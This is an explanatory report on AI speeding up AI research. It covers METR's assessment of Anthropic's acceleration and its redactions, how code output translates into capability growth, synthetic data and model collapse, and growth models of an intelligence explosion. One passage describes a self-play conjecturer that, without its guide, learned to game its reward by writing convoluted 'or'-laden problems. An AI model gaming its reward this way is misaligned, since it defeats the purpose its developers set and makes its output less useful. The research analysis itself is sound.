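The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the project for eleven weeks, from August to October. METR interviewed about fifteen staff members and studied internal data on computing, headcount and AI use.

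METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. It saw figures on the main stages of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of the AI speed-up, and forecasts for a future model, according to its list quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). However, METR could not freely use the company's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

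METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, the company's models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

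Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and when METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Anthropic's models also get close to full marks on more and more of the tests, which makes further progress harder to see. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in METR's tests of public models.

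METR's best guess is that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% of it. METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the company's training compute. It is less sure about late 2025, when other factors probably mattered more. It reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers described "signs of life".

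Readers cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed material included important intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in training methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster.

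METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. The hidden evidence therefore may not make the case stronger, though Mowshowitz reads the assessment that way. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. The public has to take this claim, one of the most important in the assessment, largely on trust.

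METR has tried to earn that trust. It took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of Claude for the work. It disclosed that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from the company, and a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also reported that Anthropic had cancelled a planned check of how Anthropic divides its computing between capabilities and safety. An evaluator that wants continued access has a reason to be lenient with the company it evaluates, and METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises the redactions.

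The assessment also made an earlier statement by Anthropic look less straightforward. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same document, the company put its best estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, which most people would round to two.

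The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen so far.

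### From more code to faster progress

By the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was merging 8 times as much code a day as in 2024. METR estimates the improvement of the company's models at about 2 times. Both figures could be right, since they measure different things, and the increase in research speed could lie between them.

Output per person is the amount of useful work each researcher gets done. The speed of research is how quickly a company finds better ways to train models. The speed of capability growth is how quickly the models improve, which also depends on how fast the company adds computing power. People often confuse these measures, and company reports don't always distinguish them. For example, OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), groups lines of code, experiments and a capability index under one heading, "outputs".

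The step from code to useful output is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, such as reading, thinking and talking to colleagues. A common formula in economics for combining two kinds of work is

output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If code rises 8-fold and the other work stays the same, output rises about 2.8-fold (the square root of 8), as it would if the researchers did everything 2.8 times as fast.

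The formula assumes that code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. If it couldn't, then even if writing code took no time, researchers could only spend all their time on the other half of the job. They would get twice as much done and need no more than twice as much code. If code could replace the other work completely, they would spend all their time on code. Twice the hours at 4 times the speed would produce the 8-fold increase in code, and they would get 4 times as much done. An 8-fold increase in code therefore suggests that researchers get between 2 and 4 times as much done, provided that the new lines are as useful as the old ones and AI helps only with code.

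Lines of code written with AI are probably less useful, because AI tends to take more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on the tasks where they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value of about 1.8 reduces the 8-fold increase in lines to 4.4-fold, and the gain in output to 2.1-fold. When code takes less effort to write, people also write things they would not have bothered with before. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error to a thousandth of its former rate. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but that doesn't mean the company gained four years of work, since it had never thought the problem worth assigning anyone to for that long. However, AI also helps with reading, analysis and planning, which would make the total gain larger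 than these figures.

When researchers get more done, research speeds up by a smaller factor, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and computing for experiments matter equally. Research then speeds up by the square root of the gain in labour, so a 2.8-fold gain in labour makes research 1.7 times as fast. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.)

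Models improve through better methods and larger training runs. If the two used to contribute equally, and research makes methods improve 1.7 times as fast while training compute grows at its old rate, capabilities improve (1.7 + 1)/2 times as fast, or about 1.3 times.

The filing that Infobae reported on gives a much larger increase in code for the third quarter, more than 45 times the 2024 level. The same steps can be applied to both figures:

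| Code per engineer, compared with 2024 | Output per person | Speed of research | Speed of capability growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times (second quarter of 2026) | 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 45 times (third quarter of 2026) | 6.7 times | 2.6 times | 1.8 times |

The bottom row comes close to METR's 1.9 partly by luck. METR's figure covers a whole year, and the table counts every new line as if an engineer had written it in 2024. Code per engineer rose more than fivefold in a single quarter, and it is hard to believe that useful work did too.

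Cotra works backward through the last two steps. If capabilities are improving twice as fast and computing is growing at its old rate, methods must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3 times, which would require researchers to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Better methods also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough guess for the gain needed today is 10 times. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own gain at about 12 times.

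This agreement means less than it seems to, because such self-reports have been unreliable. The calculation also magnifies any error in the starting figure. If that figure were METR's lower estimate of 1.4 times, methods would be improving 1.8 times as fast, and researchers would need to work only about 3 times as fast before allowing for harder ideas.

The same arithmetic helps explain Google's result. If AI has made Google's researchers 1.5 times as productive, research would go about 1.2 times as fast and capabilities would improve about 1.1 times as fast, which is too small a change to detect in a year or two of benchmark scores. A 12-fold productivity gain, like the one reported by Anthropic's staff, would more than double the speed of capability growth, and Google would almost certainly have noticed.

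## AI systems producing their own training data

A better model needs training data as well as better code and more computing power. For most of the history of language models, that data was text people had written and put online. Text can be reused, unlike the coal an engine burns, but each pass over the same text teaches a model less. According to *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026), returns usually diminish after about four passes.

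### When human text runs short

The most widely used forecast is Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), which put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A token is a piece of text that averages about 0.8 English words. The estimate allows for several passes over the same text. Epoch AI expected developers to be using the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032. Chan and colleagues still relied on this work in September 2026, when they wrote that internet data would grow too slowly to support the current rate of progress past 2028.

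A much larger stock of text would not last much longer. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that web text grows by 3% a year, while the computing that developers spend on pre-training grows fourfold each year. (Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.) Developers use extra computing most efficiently when they divide it between a larger model and more text, so four times the computing requires about twice the text. If demand doubles every year, a stock three times as large would last only about a year and a half longer.

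Running out of public text would not stop progress immediately. Developers could train larger models on the same text, which Villalobos and colleagues think could bring gains equivalent to using up to 100 times more computing power before they level off. Developers could also use images, video and private text, or have models generate more data.

### What models can supply

A model can add to the supply in at least five ways:

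| What the model produces | Example | What can keep it accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten text | A web page turned into a tutorial | The original page |
| Answers for a successor to learn from | A strong model's solutions to exercises | Only the strong model's own knowledge, unless someone filters the answers |
| Judgements | Scores for other models' answers | The human preferences that the judge learned from |
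| Practice tasks | A new programming exercise | A computer that runs the program |
| Attempts at checkable problems | A mathematical proof | A proof checker |

AI systems already rewrite web text into training data on a very large scale. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run for which the company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text. *BeyondWeb* (2025) notes that OpenAI highlighted synthetic data as a key innovation in GPT-5.

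Small models can learn entirely from synthetic text. *It's All Training* (2026) compared a model trained only on synthetic questions, reasoning and answers with two otherwise identical models, one trained on Wikipedia and one on educational documents. The model trained on synthetic text scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones. Part of the lead may come from practice at answering questions, which encyclopedia articles don't provide. The models that wrote the synthetic answers presumably got their knowledge from human text.

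Judging matters most where no program can check whether an answer is good, as in conversation. People compare pairs of answers, and a "reward model" learns to predict which answer in a pair they would prefer. It can then score far more answers than people have time to read.

### One round of practice on checkable problems

Proofs are a convenient case because software can check them. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran about 200 rounds of practice on 3,323 mathematics problems written in the proof-checking language Lean. They started with a small model of 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Copies of it served as a solver that wrote proofs, a conjecturer that wrote practice problems, and a guide that rated the practice problems.

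At the start of each round, the conjecturer writes an easier, related practice problem for each original problem that the solver has never solved. The solver then attempts every original and practice problem eight times. Lean checks each attempt and returns 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise.

The solver is then trained only on its successful proofs of problems that it got right no more than half the time. If it proved a theorem in 2 of 8 attempts, it trains on those two proofs, which makes similar steps more likely next time. The system discards all proofs of a theorem that the solver proved in 7 of 8 attempts, because the solver has little left to learn from it.

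The conjecturer trains too. Its reward for a practice problem is

(1 − s) × g

where s is the share of attempts that succeeded and g is the guide's score for relevance and clarity, from 0 to 1. A problem that the solver proved in 2 attempts out of 8, with a guide score of 0.8, earns 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Problems that the solver never proved earn nothing, and neither do the easiest 30%. The next round starts with the updated solver and conjecturer.

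After 6.3 million attempts, the small model had solved more of the problems than a related model almost 100 times its size solved with four attempts at each. This comparison favors the small model, which had made about 1,900 attempts for each original problem, counting its attempts at practice problems. But the practice problems did help. When the small model trained only on the original problems, it never solved 1,346 of them. When it also trained on practice problems, it solved almost 10% of those 1,346, although it had twice as many attempts.

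### Where new information enters

The model in this loop writes every proof, and Lean only accepts or rejects them. But that is information the model didn't have, since it could produce eight candidate proofs without knowing which were valid. If the solver succeeds with probability p, the result of one check carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

Checking whether a solver's answer is correct provides 1 bit of information when the solver succeeds half the time, 0.08 bits when it succeeds 99% of the time, and none when it always fails. The solver therefore learns most from practicing on problems that are hard but within reach. The rules of a game or the output of a running program can add information in the same way.

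Training a model on a random, unfiltered sample of its own text adds no new information, because the sample is a noisy copy of what the model already contains. Using a model to rewrite existing documents adds no facts about the world beyond those in the original documents and the rewriting model. Rewriting can still help, because a model doesn't learn everything in a document from one version of it.

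A checker also has to be accurate. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that trained on 500 real images of handwritten digits and then on its own output for 40 rounds. Without a filter, its digits degraded badly. When an outside checker removed poor images, the digits looked about as good as those from a model trained on all 60,000 real images. But in the paper's mathematical model, the trained system gradually converges on what the checker treats as correct, including its mistakes. Early gains then level off or even reverse unless the checker is perfect.

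### Model collapse

In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues published a study in *Nature* of what happens when each model trains only on the previous model's output. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), rare events in the original data vanished and the models' behaviour narrowed. Researchers call this model collapse.

Chance alone can cause this loss of variety. Suppose a fact appears in 1 sentence out of 1,000, and each model trains on 1,000 sentences from its predecessor. There is a 37% chance that the fact is missing from the next model's training data, in which case later models can't learn it either. Rare facts therefore tend to disappear first, while common ones last much longer.

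The *Nature* set-up discarded the original data after the first round, which developers have no reason to do. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out that the leading companies already hold text from before AI writing became common online. If they add synthetic data to that text instead of replacing it, errors need not build up.

To see why, suppose that each model estimates an average, and each batch of data brings a random error with a typical size of 1. If every batch replaces the last, the estimate follows a random walk, which is also how *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes the process. The expected squared error grows by 1 each round and reaches 100 after 100 rounds. If the batches accumulate, the newest is only half of the data in round 2, a third in round 3, and so on, so its error counts for less each time. The expected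 squared error is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65, even though the share of real data falls towards zero.

Language models are more complicated than an average, and the reply has limits. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proved that accumulating data can prevent collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models, but that some models collapse anyway. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) notes that some researchers think accumulation only delays the problem. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites a concern that languages with little text online may suffer collapse earlier and more severely, as the example of the rare fact would suggest.

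The kind of synthetic text matters as well. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), which trained more than 1,000 models, found no degradation from rephrased web text. Mixtures that included textbook-style text written from scratch by a model did show the patterns that collapse theory predicts. The study covered only one round of training on synthetic data, so it is weak evidence about what happens after many.

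AI text is also accumulating on the web, whether or not developers want it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that this share was rising by 8 percentage points a year. The share was 11.6% on the best-connected sites and 27.5% on the least connected. This is much milder than the *Nature* set-up, because people choose what to publish and older pages often stay online, but it makes new human text harder to find.

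### What rewriting adds

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* found that a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds natural text could reach the same accuracy 5 to 10 times as fast as natural text alone. That comparison did not include the computation needed to rephrase the text.

In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) included the compute used to produce synthetic data. By their count, training on a token takes 6 operations for each parameter of the new model, and producing a rewritten token takes another 4 for each parameter of the rewriter. If the two models are the same size, producing and training on a rewritten token takes two-thirds more compute than training on a natural one. If a model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrites text for one with 22 billion, it takes only about 5% more.

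This helps explain why the best share of rewritten text rose with the size of the training run, from under 10% in the smallest to 32% in the largest. In the largest run, rewriting lowered the model's average prediction error from 1.061 to 0.983 bits per byte of text, or about 7%, with the same total computing. A rewriter's ability doesn't set a firm limit on its successor's, since the new model predicted text better than its rewriter on 10 of 16 sources after about a tenth as much training.

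The rewriter in that experiment had learned from data the new model never saw, including better mathematics and code. In a second experiment, which came closer to self-supply, Roberts and colleagues made the rewriter and the new model the same size and gave them the same 5 billion tokens of human text. The rewriter got only 1,000 sample rewrites from a stronger model to teach it the task. Training on its rewrites still beat training on the human text alone at every model size they tried, up to 3 billion parameters.

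Yu and Xiong found that their rewriting method made a limited stock of text 3.4 to 5.2 times as useful for training as repeating it unchanged did. If that held for the largest models, and demand for text doubled every year, the method would postpone the shortage by about two years. This is a rough estimate at best, because their models had at most 2 billion parameters.

However, the feedback from one model to the next looks weak. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that increasing the rewriter's size beyond 1 billion parameters brought almost no further gain for most kinds of rewriting. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* found no consistent benefit beyond about 8 billion. A much more capable model would therefore not give its successor much better rewritten text. Yu and Xiong retrained their rewriter each time the main model stopped improving,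 and the gains stopped after three rounds. Rewriting is useful, but like the fuel saving at a coal mine, its benefit doesn't grow with each round.

### Tasks without human examples

The feedback could be stronger when a model sets its own tasks, because a better model can set harder ones. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model proposes and solves programming tasks, and the right answers come from running the code. People supply no example tasks, although the model was pre-trained on human text.

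In several experiments of this kind, improvement soon levelled off. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a 15-round run of R-Zero, a system that makes up mathematics questions and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. Accuracy peaked in round 4 and later declined. A majority vote can make a model more consistent, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the attempts share.

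*Tool-R0* (2026) applied the idea to using software tools. Smaller models typically peaked around the third round, while a larger one was still improving after five. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) tested a method that amounts to imitation, and the gains stopped after three of the six rounds.

Bailey and colleagues kept their system improving for much longer, using Lean to check the proofs. But when they removed the guide, the conjecturer learned to write long, convoluted statements full of alternatives joined by "or". The share of such problems rose from under 10% in the original set to more than 80%. Lean still checked the proofs correctly, but the problems were less useful as preparation for the original ones.

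Restoring the guide kept the problems simple but raised the projected ceiling only from 65.5% to 67.1% of the original problems. All these models are small, and the *Tool-R0* result suggests that larger ones can continue for longer, so the ceilings may not apply to the best models of late 2026.

### From checkable problems to other fields

Training a model on mathematics can improve its other skills. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each. Training on automatically checked mathematics problems raised the model's score on a programming test from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the problems involved almost no programming. It also raised the score on an open-ended conversation test from 26.5% to 64.2%. A copy trained on conversations scored by a reward model reached 79.4% on the conversation test.

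Conversation training also raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 71.6% to 79.2%, almost exactly as much as mathematics training did. Because such different kinds of training had nearly the same effect, they may mostly be bringing out skills the model had already learned in pre-training. Most of the gain on checkable tasks also came with only 1,000 prompts. This is encouraging evidence that skills carry over, but it doesn't show whether years of practice at proofs would make a model good at biology.

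Much AI research produces a score within hours, but Chan and colleagues expect fields such as biology to depend more on feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive. Bailey and colleagues' small model needed 6.3 million attempts at problems whose solutions software could check. Running that many laboratory experiments at $100 each would cost $630 million, and many experiments cost more than $100 and take weeks.

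A company could instead train a judge to predict the results, much as reward models predict human preferences. A model trained with that judge would tend to learn the judge's mistakes along with its knowledge, as in Yi and colleagues' analysis. Correcting those mistakes would take real experiments.

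## When a loop speeds up and when it fades

When a technology helps with its own research, each improvement lets the technology do more research but also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next improvement takes more work. Economists weigh these opposing effects with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth, and several recent models of an intelligence explosion start from it.

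### The growth equation

How fast a technology improves depends on how much research goes into it and on how far it has already come:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and E is research effort, counted in researchers or their equivalent. The exponent λ measures how much extra parallel effort adds. When λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. When it is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The effect of β, which measures diminishing returns, is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

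growth rate = E^λ / A^β

If β is 1 and effort stays the same, the growth rate halves every time the technology gets twice as good. If β is 0.2, the growth rate falls by only 13%.

Steady growth therefore needs rising effort, with each doubling of effort producing r = λ/β doublings of quality. Chip density doubled about every two years while research effort doubled about every ten, so r was about 5. If λ was 1, β was about 0.2.

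Once AI does all the research, research effort, E, depends on how good the AI is. Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips, and A measures how efficiently AI systems run on them. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a brilliant one can replace, but Chan and colleagues assume the same relationship holds for improvements that make each system smarter rather than more efficient. They call this assumption potentially questionable.

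Replacing E with a multiple of A gives

growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the technology improves. That is the same as r being above 1. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which also has its threshold at 1.)

### Three runs of the loop

The table shows how many months each doubling of quality takes when AI does all the research, λ is 1, and the first doubling takes a year. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

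| Doubling | r = 0.67 (β = 1.5) | r = 1 (β = 1) | r = 2 (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 17 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Third | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| Fourth | 34 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 48 | 12 | 3 |
| All five | 135 | 60 | 34 |

When r is 0.67, the loop fades. The technology keeps improving, but the fifth doubling takes four years. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When r is 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 41 months.

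Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Some limit would slow growth first, as overcrowding does in a growing animal population, but the equation is still useful if it fits well over a large range before then. The infinity also depends partly on the formula. If the growth rate rose with the logarithm of A instead of a power of A, growth would still outpace any exponential, but A would stay finite at every date.

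A fading loop can still matter a great deal, because full automation might begin with a large jump in research effort. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. This assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems.

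Suppose software quality was doubling every year and this jump made it grow ten times as fast. If r was 0.67, as in the first column, growth would then slow, returning to its old rate after about 2.6 years, when quality had risen 100-fold. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 6.6 years. So an r below 1 rules out lasting acceleration, but not a few years of very fast progress.

### Ten times faster in a year and a half

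Chan and colleagues use the equation to estimate how quickly AI progress could speed up after full automation. They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of the central estimates for three fields of AI in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). With these values, r is about 1.4 and λ − β is 0.39. Each time software quality doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the last.

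For growth to become ten times as fast, quality has to double about 8.5 times, which they round up to nine. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how quickly better software halves the computing needed to train a model to a given level. The nine doublings then take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

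This calculation is cautious because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump from adding millions of AI researchers, but it also makes the generous assumptions that r stays the same through a roughly 500-fold improvement and that neither computing nor data holds the research back. If the same series continued, every remaining doubling would fit into the next two months. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of a star researcher couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

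A λ of 1.40 is also hard to believe, because it means doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and have more confidence in the ratio r than in either exponent. If λ were 1 and r were still 1.4, β would be 0.72, and the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. Two loops with the same r can therefore accelerate at quite different rates.

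### Estimating r

When quality and effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort. Both are hard to measure for AI.

Ho and Whitfill measured effort by the number of papers published in a field. They measured quality using earlier estimates of how fast better software had reduced the computing needed for a given result. Those estimates were average rates for a whole period rather than yearly records, so Ho and Whitfill used Bayesian statistics, which start from broad assumptions about the exponents and narrow them as far as the data allow. They had so little data that the ranges for the exponents stayed wide.

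Their second method used OpenAI's inputs after late 2022. The company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing about 3.7-fold, while the software efficiency of language models roughly tripled. If computing counts for two-thirds of research effort, r is about 0.96.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a newer estimate, based mainly on the computing needed to run a model, which determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can support. The paper compares this estimate with earlier work, including a 2024 estimate for computer chess, where the data are better because rating lists record each program's strength.

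| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, from paper counts | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, from paper counts | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), from paper counts | about 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Language models, from OpenAI's staff and computing | 0.96 | – |
| AI efficiency, from Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

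Only one of these ranges lies entirely above 1, and none lies entirely below it. Most of the central estimates suggest acceleration, but the one for chess, which has the best record of progress, is below 1.

Paper counts miss ideas that come from other fields. For example, language models rely on residual connections (shortcuts that carry signals past some of a network's layers), an idea that owed a lot to computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think counting outside research would probably raise r, because staff and computing have grown more slowly in academia than at AI companies. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's basic training, and including them would raise r too.

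The growth of computing power probably biases the estimates the other way. All the recent AI estimates cover years when developers were using far more computing power each year, and some software improvements help much more at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. Some of the progress that researchers credit to software may therefore have depended on more computing power, and the same research might have achieved less with a fixed stock of chips.

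Ho and Whitfill work out how much this could matter under a common formula:

research effort = people^(1/3) × computing^(2/3)

Under one formula, if the number of AI researchers doubles and the computing available for experiments stays the same, research effort rises by only 26%. This divides r by three, so the figure for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63 and the others also fall below 1. Other formulas give very different answers, so the result depends heavily on how far clever researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments.

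Even without that problem, r would be uncertain because estimates of software progress differ widely. Tadepalli assumes that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which puts r just above 1. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly progress in training efficiency that range from 1.5-fold for small models to 10-fold for estimates that include every stage of training. With the same growth in staff, those two figures would give r values of about 0.5 and 2.7.

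In Tadepalli's simulations, which also require AI to take over new tasks quickly enough, 49% of cases led to an explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning everything else in the model combined.

Past progress may also be a poor guide to future progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites a study of algorithms, mostly outside AI. On large problems, about a quarter of the algorithm families studied doubled in efficiency more than once a year on average over several decades, while close to half barely improved. AI software has been in the fast group so far, but its r must eventually fall below 1 as it approaches physical and mathematical limits. For example, if a program already uses half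 of its hardware's capacity, better code can at most double its speed.

### The loop in 2026

These estimates describe a loop in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop as it is now, with people still doing much of the work. They multiply the strength of each step: how much a more capable AI raises research effort, how much the added effort improves training methods, and how much the improved methods raise capability. If the product is above 1, progress can accelerate without more people or chips.

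By their estimate, the loop would reach the required strength of 1 if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by 15%. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest that the increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, which would put the loop's strength at about 0.6.

Suppose extra people or chips raise the quality of AI software by 1%. A loop with a strength of 0.6 then adds another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, bringing the total gain to 2.5%. At a strength of 0.8 the total would be 5%, and at 0.9 it would be 10%. AI progress could therefore speed up considerably before the loop was strong enough to sustain itself.

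The 0.6 figure is very rough. It relies on the kind of self-report that has misled researchers before. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper also finds that the 9% has been rising.

### Several loops at once

A software loop doesn't run in isolation. Better AI can also help to design chips, and better chips can run more AI. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a condition for several such loops running together. In its simplest form, each sector contributes its automated share f, the fraction of its research that machines do, divided by its β. Growth becomes explosive if the contributions add up to more than 1:

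f₁/β₁ + f₂/β₂ + … > 1

To see why, take software and hardware, with λ at 1. The amount of AI labour depends on the quality of both, since efficient software and fast chips each let a company run more AI researchers. Suppose AI labour rises by 1%. If AI does a fifth of hardware research, hardware research effort rises by about 0.2%. In the long run, hardware quality then rises by 0.2% divided by β. Software improves in the same way, and both gains feed back into AI labour. If they add up to more than the original 1%, the next round is larger than the first.

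Davidson and colleagues' thresholds correspond to a β of about 1 for software and 0.2 for hardware:

| What AI automates | From software | From hardware | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All software research, nothing else | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 20% of hardware research, nothing else | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 13% of the work in every sector | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| All software research and 5% of everything else | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

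Automating software research alone puts the system right at the threshold between speeding up and fading. Automating a fifth of hardware research has the same effect, because hardware has had much better returns to research. In the third row, software and hardware fall just short of the threshold, and the rest of the economy makes up the difference, partly through an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research.

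The economic loop can also run inside a single company. Better models bring in more revenue, which buys more chips for building better models. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening.

Davidson and colleagues simulated the case in the last row using recent trends in AI progress, and the model reached infinite output within six years. They assumed that AI does all software research, which was far from true in 2026. The result also depends on returns to research holding up while the technology improves by many orders of magnitude.

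Without the 5% in other sectors, the sum would be 1 and growth would stay exponential. Even if r for software were only 0.63, AI could make up the shortfall by taking over about 7% of hardware research. So showing that software alone can't sustain an explosion doesn't rule one out if AI also becomes useful to chip engineers. But the condition leaves out how long each loop takes, and a gain in chip research may take years to reach a data centre.

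### Did computers already do a fifth of chip research?

Computers have helped design chips for decades. If they had already passed the 20% threshold, the model would seem to predict an explosion that never happened. Whether they passed it depends on how we define a share of research.

By 1981, IBM's programs were doing nearly all the wiring on most of its chips, but wiring is only one step in chip design. According to the ITRS figures, designing a chip with 2011 methods took over 99% less labour than designing the same chip would have taken in 1990. But that saving is weak evidence of how much faster research would go if computers improved again.

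The model requires an estimate of how much research effort rises when computers get better, and the ITRS figures allow a rough one. New design software multiplied designers' productivity by about 5 between 1990 and 2011, which is 2.3 doublings. Chip quality doubled about 10.5 times in the same period. Each doubling in chip quality therefore went with about 0.22 doublings in design productivity, or an automated share of 22%. Counting the reuse of old circuit blocks as the work of computers would raise that share to 62%. But some of the software's gains came from better algorithms that people invented, not from faster chips, and excluding those gains would lower the share.

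Design is only part of chip research, however, and computers probably did less of the research on manufacturing. If design made up half of the research and computers did nothing in the other half, their share would fall from 22% to 11%. The true share was probably about a fifth or less, but these figures aren't enough to be sure.

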